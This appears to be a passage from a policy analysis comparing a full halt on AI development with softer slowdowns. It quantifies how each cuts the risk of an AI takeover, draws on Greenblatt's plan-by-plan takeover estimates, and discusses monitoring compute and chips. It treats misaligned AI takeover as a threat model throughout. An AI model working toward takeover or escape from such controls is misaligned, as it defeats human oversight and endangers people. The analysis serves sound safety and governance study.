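We can compare these views by assuming that the risk halves each time researchers gain a fixed amount of extra time. If it halves every year, a two-year delay removes 75% of the risk and a ten-year halt removes 99.9%, so the delay achieves about 75% of the halt's risk reduction. The table applies the same calculation to shorter delays and slower safety research. The halving times are rough interpretations of the arguments, since neither Amodei nor MIRI has proposed one.

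| View of safety research | Length of halt | Share kept by a two-year delay | By a 16-month delay | By a seven-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, close to Amodei's view: risk halves every year | 10 years | 75% | 60% | 33% |
| Intermediate: risk halves every three years | 10 years | 41% | 29% | 14% |
| Slow, close to MIRI's view: risk halves every ten years | 30 years | 15% | 10% | 4% |

The softer measure therefore gives up "most" of the benefit on MIRI's view of safety research, but not on Amodei's if it gains at least a year. If AI assistance cuts the gain to seven months, the measure gives up most of the benefit on every view in the table. On the slow view, a five-year delay would keep about a third of the benefit, which fits MIRI's concession about a five-year pause.

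Risk may not fall this smoothly. If alignment depends on one missing discovery, a delay might remove nearly all the risk if it is long enough for researchers to make that discovery, and none otherwise. The model also holds only if researchers make equally good use of a month under either approach. A halt would leave them studying the same generation of AI systems for years, while a gradual slowdown would keep giving them newer ones. But companies that are still competing would spend part of the extra time improving capabilities. If they spent half of a 16-month delay that way, it would be worth about eight months.

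Leaving some developers out of a slowdown can limit the time it gains. Open-weight models were only six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Suppose a slowdown covered only the leading closed models, and the open-weight developers kept their pace. If the leaders postponed a cyber capability by two years, open-weight models would still reach it six or seven months after the closed models would have. The open-weight developers might take a little longer without a leader to copy, but on the fast view of safety research, a delay of about seven months achieves only a third of what a halt would, even if the leading companies keep strictly to their limits.

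### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, estimated in 2025 how the risk of an AI takeover depends on political will. Charbel Raphael, who criticised the estimates, set them out in a table with the probability of each scenario. The last column below compares each plan with Plan D, the most likely scenario. The risk is 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, a reduction of 38 points.

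| Plan | Who is willing to act | Chance of the scenario | Takeover risk | Share of Plan A's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major powers, through a strong international agreement | 5% | 7% | 100% |
| B | The US government, without such an agreement | 10% | 13% | 84% |
| C | The leading company, which spends its lead on safety | 25% | 20% | 66% |
| D | A small safety group inside a company that won't slow down | 45% | 45% | Starting point |
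| E | Almost nobody | 15% | 75% | None; the risk rises |

Plan C, the closest to voluntary limits, keeps about two-thirds of what Plan A achieves. On these figures, the critics are wrong. Plan B does even better, but it doesn't clearly count as a softer measure. When Charbel Raphael doubted that the United States could spend one to three years on safety with China so close behind, Greenblatt replied briefly, pointing to sabotage of Chinese AI companies.

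Greenblatt's scenarios differ in more than the length of the delay, since a company that willingly uses its lead to work on safety is probably more careful in everything else it does. If only half of the 25-point difference between Plans C and D comes from the delay, a law that forced the same delay on a reluctant company would provide only about a third of Plan A's benefit.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* is much more pessimistic about Plan C. It assumes a responsible leader with a lead of one to 12 months, and still calls a misaligned takeover "arguably the most likely outcome". Someone who believed that would presumably put Plan D's risk higher than 45%. If the risks were 40% under Plan C and 60% under Plan D, Plan C would keep 20 of the 53 points of risk reduction, or 38%, and the critics would be right.

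Plan C gives up less if Plan A is riskier than Greenblatt estimates. The AI Futures Project recommends a version of Plan A in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with that agreement, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If Plan A left a risk of 15% instead of 7% and Greenblatt's other figures stayed the same, Plan C's share of Plan A's risk reduction would rise to 83%.

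### When a halt is worth its extra hazard

A softer measure can give up most of the benefit and still be the better choice, because a halt also creates more enforcement hazard. The halt is better only if

extra AI risk it removes > extra hazard it creates

The left side equals the risk a halt removes multiplied by the share that the softer measure gives up.

The values in this example are invented. Suppose AI risk is 20% and a halt would remove three-quarters of it, or 15 percentage points. A softer measure that kept 60% of that reduction would remove nine points, six fewer than the halt. If the halt created a hazard of 5% and the softer measure created one of 0.5%, the halt would add 4.5 points more hazard, so it would still be better by 1.5 points. The table shows how far each input could move, with the others unchanged, before the softer measure became better.

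| Input | Value in the example | The halt is better if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk without a slowdown | 20% | Above 15% |
| Part of that risk a halt removes | 75% | Above 56% |
| Share the softer measure keeps | 60% | Below 70% |
| Extra hazard from the halt | 4.5 points | Below 6 points |

Small changes to any of the four inputs reverse the answer, and informed people disagree most about the first. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction at around 10%, and that Amodei has given 10% to 25% for a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Greenblatt's worst scenario has a takeover risk of 75%. The halt in the example isn't worth its hazard at 10%, where it removes only three percentage points more risk than the softer measures, but at 75% it removes 22.5 points more, and its hazard would have to be enormous to outweigh that.

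The inputs also tend to be correlated. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard will expect both a high risk and little benefit from a short delay. If they put the risk at 75% and the share kept at 10%, the halt removes about 51 more points of risk than the softer measures do. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy might put the risk at 10% and the share kept at 75%, and the halt then removes fewer than two extra points. Whether enforcement adds three points of hazard or six will not change either person's mind, so the question matters mainly to people whose estimates fall in between.

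The hazard figure also depends on how people compare disasters. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive catastrophes such as wars, but not a misaligned superintelligence. Someone who agrees and cares mostly about extinction might count a 5% chance of war as equal to a 1% chance of AI catastrophe. A permanent world dictatorship would be harder to discount, since nobody could recover from it.

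The comparison so far assumes that the measures are already in force. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. If a halt has a 10% chance of adoption and a softer measure has a 50% chance, then in the example the halt reduces expected AI risk by 1.5 points and the softer measure by 4.5, before counting any chance that unenforced limits collapse. This is a good argument for working on softer measures, unless they make a later halt less likely.

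### Do softer measures prepare a halt or forfeit it?

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers four reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. The table gives examples and adds the likely effect of softer measures.

| What governments could lose | How hard it is to reverse | Likely effect of softer measures |
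|---|---|---|
| The ability to find existing chips | Difficult | Location checks help |
| Training limits that still catch dangerous runs | Almost impossible once methods have improved | Limits on research compute may help; release rules don't |
| The chance to stop before a catastrophically dangerous model exists | Almost impossible | An early capability threshold helps; a late one may not |
| Public willingness to give up further progress | Difficult | Continued releases may deepen dependence on AI |
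| Rivals' consent to inspections | Reversible | Shared data and practice inspections help |

A slowdown that only delays product launches could therefore make a later halt harder, because AI-assisted research would continue privately. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a treaty can no longer control it by tracking a few thousand human researchers. Barnett also expects AI companies to gain political influence as they grow and to use it against restraint. He warns that the point of no return may not be visible, so a government that waits for clear evidence may find out too late that it has passed it.

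The reply is that governments can't enforce a halt until they have set up monitoring and built some trust. MIRI's own plan starts with information sharing and practice inspections for this reason. Barnett's recommendations for now are also mild. He wants governments to track chips, sell small buyers remote access to chips instead of the chips themselves, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and exchange the locations of major data centres with rivals. Governments could also place resident inspectors in AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. He says none of this amounts to a halt and that the costs today would be relatively small.

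The monitoring may also be affordable. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the results. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that about 99% of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Embedded evaluators and software location checks could let governments practise using parts of such a system before agreeing to any halt.

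A softer slowdown might leave enough time to build the system for a halt, depending on which tools the halt would need. On MIRI's timetable, a 16-month delay would be long enough to register most large clusters, while a three-month delay would be long enough to register only the bigger ones. Neither would be nearly long enough for licence locks inside chips, which may not be widespread before 2032. A halt that began sooner would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and power meters.
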